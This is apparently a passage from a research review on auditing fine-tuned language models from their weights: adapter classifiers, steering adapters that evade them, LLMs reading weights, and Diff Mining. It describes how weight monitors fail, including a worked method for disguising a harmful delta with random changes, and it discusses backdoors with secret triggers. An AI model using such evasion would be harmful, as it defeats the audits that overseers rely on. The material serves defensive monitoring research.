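A classifier could separate the healthy SFT adapters from the harmful DPO adapters by recognising DPO, reversed preferences, or any other setting that differed between the runs. Even the seeds differed, since Paul varied them for the healthy adapters and fixed them for the main DPO groups. The classifier might therefore flag a harmless adapter trained with ordinary DPO and pass a harmful one trained with SFT. Testing it on both of these kinds of adapter would show which difference it detects.

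A classifier can do very badly on an unfamiliar method. Paul trained one version on healthy and DPO adapters, then tested whether it scored the steering adapters as highly as the DPO ones. Every steering adapter scored below every DPO adapter, giving an AUC of 0.00. The held-out sycophancy adapters gave the same result.

Paul concludes that such a monitor would classify steering-based attacks as safe, but the AUC alone doesn't establish that. If the DPO adapters scored 0.99, the steering adapters 0.90 and the healthy ones 0.01, the AUC between steering and DPO would still be 0.00, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag both the DPO and steering adapters and not the healthy ones. The missing comparison is between the steering adapters and the healthy ones.

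The steering adapters were also broken, making the model produce repetitive, incoherent text at every strength Paul tried. Llama Guard, the safety classifier, counted this text as unsafe, while GPT-4o found no harmful answers among 300. A working adapter made without DPO would be a more useful test. Paul explains that his steering adapters have nearly all their strength in one direction, whereas training spreads it over several, so the adapter classifier may simply have responded to this difference.

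Paul then tested whether the classifier's score predicts harm. He gave the models 330 harmful requests and measured how often they complied. The average was 11.2% for the healthy adapters, 15.3% for reversed helpfulness and 26.6% for reversed harmlessness. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and the compliance rate was 0.72.

The classifier could produce this correlation without measuring how harmful an adapter is. The healthy adapters all scored near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999, so the score is close to a yes-or-no label. With 10 healthy adapters and 14 others, a yes-or-no label alone could reach a rank correlation of 0.85 if every DPO adapter were more harmful than every healthy one. Paul also acknowledges that the boundary between the groups drives the result.

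Within the reversed-harmlessness group, the delta's norm and compliance had a rank correlation of about 0.99, and both rose with the number of training steps. An inspector who already knows what kind of training took place could use the norm to estimate its severity, but the norm can't identify the kind of training. The correlation was much weaker for reversed helpfulness (0.37), perhaps because a test of harmful requests doesn't measure unhelpfulness.

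Paul also trained classifiers on the models' activations, and these separated the two DPO groups perfectly at every layer. He treats this as independent confirmation because the classifiers' directions had a cosine of at most 0.098 with the deltas' output directions. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the outputs of query and value matrices are vectors inside the attention heads, whose coordinates don't correspond to those of the residual stream. A low cosine between directions in different spaces isn't evidence that two methods use different information. The perfect score at every layer may mean only that these two groups are easy to tell apart.

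A dishonest developer who can build a model to pass behavioural tests could also disguise its weights. Suppose a fully fine-tuned delta has a leverage of 1,000, so a random change of the same size has a thousandth of its effect on predictions. Adding such a random change would barely alter the model's behaviour on typical text. But the resulting delta would have a cosine of only about 0.71 with the original and, if a few directions had held most of the original's strength, roughly twice its stable rank. None of Paul's adapters were disguised, so his results don't show how well the classifier would work on one that was.

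### Inferring other parts of a model's history

Paul's classifier belongs to a wider field that treats trained weights as data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for understanding, representing and generating weights. One common approach is to collect many trained networks, label each with a known property, and train a second network, called a meta-model, to predict that property from the weights.

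Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, notes that much of this work has aimed to recover training settings and test performance. Settings are a sensible target because the learning rate and number format can greatly change a delta's size and sparsity.

A meta-model can learn to predict a label from any property that correlates with it. If one developer publishes 300 DPO adapters of rank 16 and another publishes 300 SFT adapters of rank 64, a meta-model could label every adapter correctly from its rank alone. Splitting the 600 adapters at random into training and test sets wouldn't reveal this, because both developers would appear in both sets. The test set would need to come from developers whose adapters were not in the training set.

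Dataset size is also hard to recover from the norm of a delta. Each of Paul's DPO runs had only 200 examples, yet the norm rose steadily with the number of steps. At eight pairs per step, a 2,000-step run went through its dataset 80 times, for 16,000 pairs in all. A large norm therefore can't by itself distinguish 16,000 different examples from 200 repeated ones. Other features of the delta might, since repeated examples supply the same inputs each time.

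A model's ancestry should be easier to recover than its objective. When two models share an SFT stage, their deltas from the pretrained model are nearly parallel. This similarity is evidence of their shared ancestry, but it makes their objectives harder to study.

### Language models that read weights

A general-purpose language model can sometimes interpret a network's weights without being built as a meta-model. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and asked which game the network had learned. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the network, but it identified the correct game for all four networks tested (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway).

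The task gives away more than it seems to. Each game takes place on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and the network receives five numbers for each cell. The prompt labels these numbers by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, shows that three lines of code reveal most of the answer. The first layer connects each of the 500 inputs to 32 hidden units, so it contains 16,000 of the network's weights. For each input, Goedecke computes

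strength = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

and draws the results as a map of the grid. In Breakout, the strong "agent" inputs form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the strong inputs for moving objects trace the maze.

These maps probably arise because a weight whose input is always zero gets no gradient. Breakout's paddle never leaves the bottom row, so the "agent" weights for all the other rows get no gradient. The first layer therefore records where objects appeared during training.

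The experiment gives information about the data, but it doesn't test whether the weights reveal the objective, because all four networks were trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning and Astra's prompt stated this. Inputs are also easier to map to meanings here than in a language model, where a single weight has no label such as "agent, bottom row".

A much smaller model can do the same task. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reused the published prompts with a 27-billion-parameter model. It identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after 46 to 65 minutes each, with stated confidence of 72% to 88%, though Willison tried each of these games only once. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests that Astra probably learned the skill from earlier experiments in which people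 did the same thing.

Takehi and colleagues also worked with larger networks, but under different rules. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra read raw weights only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, and that it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights of every real language model. The table covers the experiments on what a network learned.

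| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,000 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape that an image generator draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 |
| Name a small text model's language | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Pick the sycophantic model | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Pick the sycophantic model | 270 million | Python and attention patterns | 3 of 3 |

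In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) examines how much each result proves. The image generators' output layers connect hidden units directly to pixels, so their weights already look somewhat like pictures of the shapes. For the text models, Takehi and colleagues removed the input and output layers, which makes the task harder. Astra named the right language in all six attempts on three models, but with a confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62 among three candidates. It also identified exactly which attention heads copy earlier text, which measurements of the models confirmed. Maier notes that Astra used a published method people had developed for finding such heads.

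The test with sycophantic models is the closest to inspecting an unknown adapter, because it uses a real language model and asks about a behaviour that training introduced. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. It succeeded on three pairs after Takehi and colleagues let it choose texts and see how the models distributed their attention over them. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this success is weak evidence. The earlier failures show only that Astra couldn't extract the information with the tools it had, and the weights may still contain it.

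In the post's best-known result, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model was known to get stuck in loops. According to Maier, 93% of its answers hit the length limit before the change and 33% afterwards. Astra could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems while it worked. Goedecke describes its approach as ordinary steering. Astra wrote pairs of looping and non-looping texts, found the weights that contributed most to the difference, and reduced their effect.

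Goedecke concludes that a competent human researcher could have done the same. For someone with an unknown delta, it matters more that Astra found the fault partly by running the model. The same procedure raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Removing one known obstacle is a much narrower task than working out everything that training changed.

### Comparing outputs instead

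If running the model is allowed, one can look for what it learned without examining the weights at all. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model on ordinary web text. For a possible next token v after a context x, they compute

Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

At each position, they note the K tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how often each token appears in these lists and keep the K most frequent.

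A model that has learned about baking may give the word "cake" a slightly higher probability even in a text about football. Suppose the probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.000015. The model would still almost never write the word, so reading its answers would not reveal the change. But the logit has risen by about 0.4, and if this happens in thousands of contexts, "cake" will reach the top of a list of the words whose logits rose most.

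Kocher and colleagues say Diff Mining reveals fine-tuning "objectives", meaning the content a model learns from the fine-tuning data. They made this content harder to find by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data, then compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method based on average changes in activations. Diff Mining found a higher share of relevant tokens at every mixture, up to two parts pretraining text to one part fine-tuning data. An automated investigator that could question both models also identified the subject more accurately with Diff Mining's list than with the earlier method's results.

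In models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. That is a useful start for an investigator who doesn't know what to look for, but it misses most of them.

The method can also separate several subjects. Kocher and colleagues put the logit increases into a matrix M, with one row for each context and one column for each token, and approximate it as a product of two much smaller matrices:

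M ≈ CT

None of the entries can be negative. Each row of T is a topic, a weighted list of tokens that tend to rise together, and C records how strongly each context expresses each topic. In one test, the model had learned false facts about both cake baking and Python comments. One topic contained words about baking in English and Chinese, and another contained words about code. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalized fragments from the headings of the artificial documents used in training. The outputs therefore contained a trace of the training data's formatting as well as its content.

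Diff Mining gives its results as words, whereas a singular direction takes further work to interpret. Diff Mining also needs only logits, so an investigator could use it on a model whose weights are private, provided the base model's logits are available and both models use the same tokenizer.

Weights are more useful when the important behaviour appears only in unusual contexts. Kocher and colleagues found that multilingual text could reveal behaviours that depend on the prompt's language, which their usual web text could miss. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase is harder to find this way, because the outputs may look normal on any text that lacks the phrase. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring method relies on the fact that the delta contains the backdoor even if the phrase never appears.

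Weights can also reveal how a model was trained when its outputs don't. From maths scores alone, an investigator would have little reason to suspect that the GRPO models Lu and colleagues compared were trained with different methods, but the stable ranks of the deltas clearly distinguish LoRA from random sparse training.
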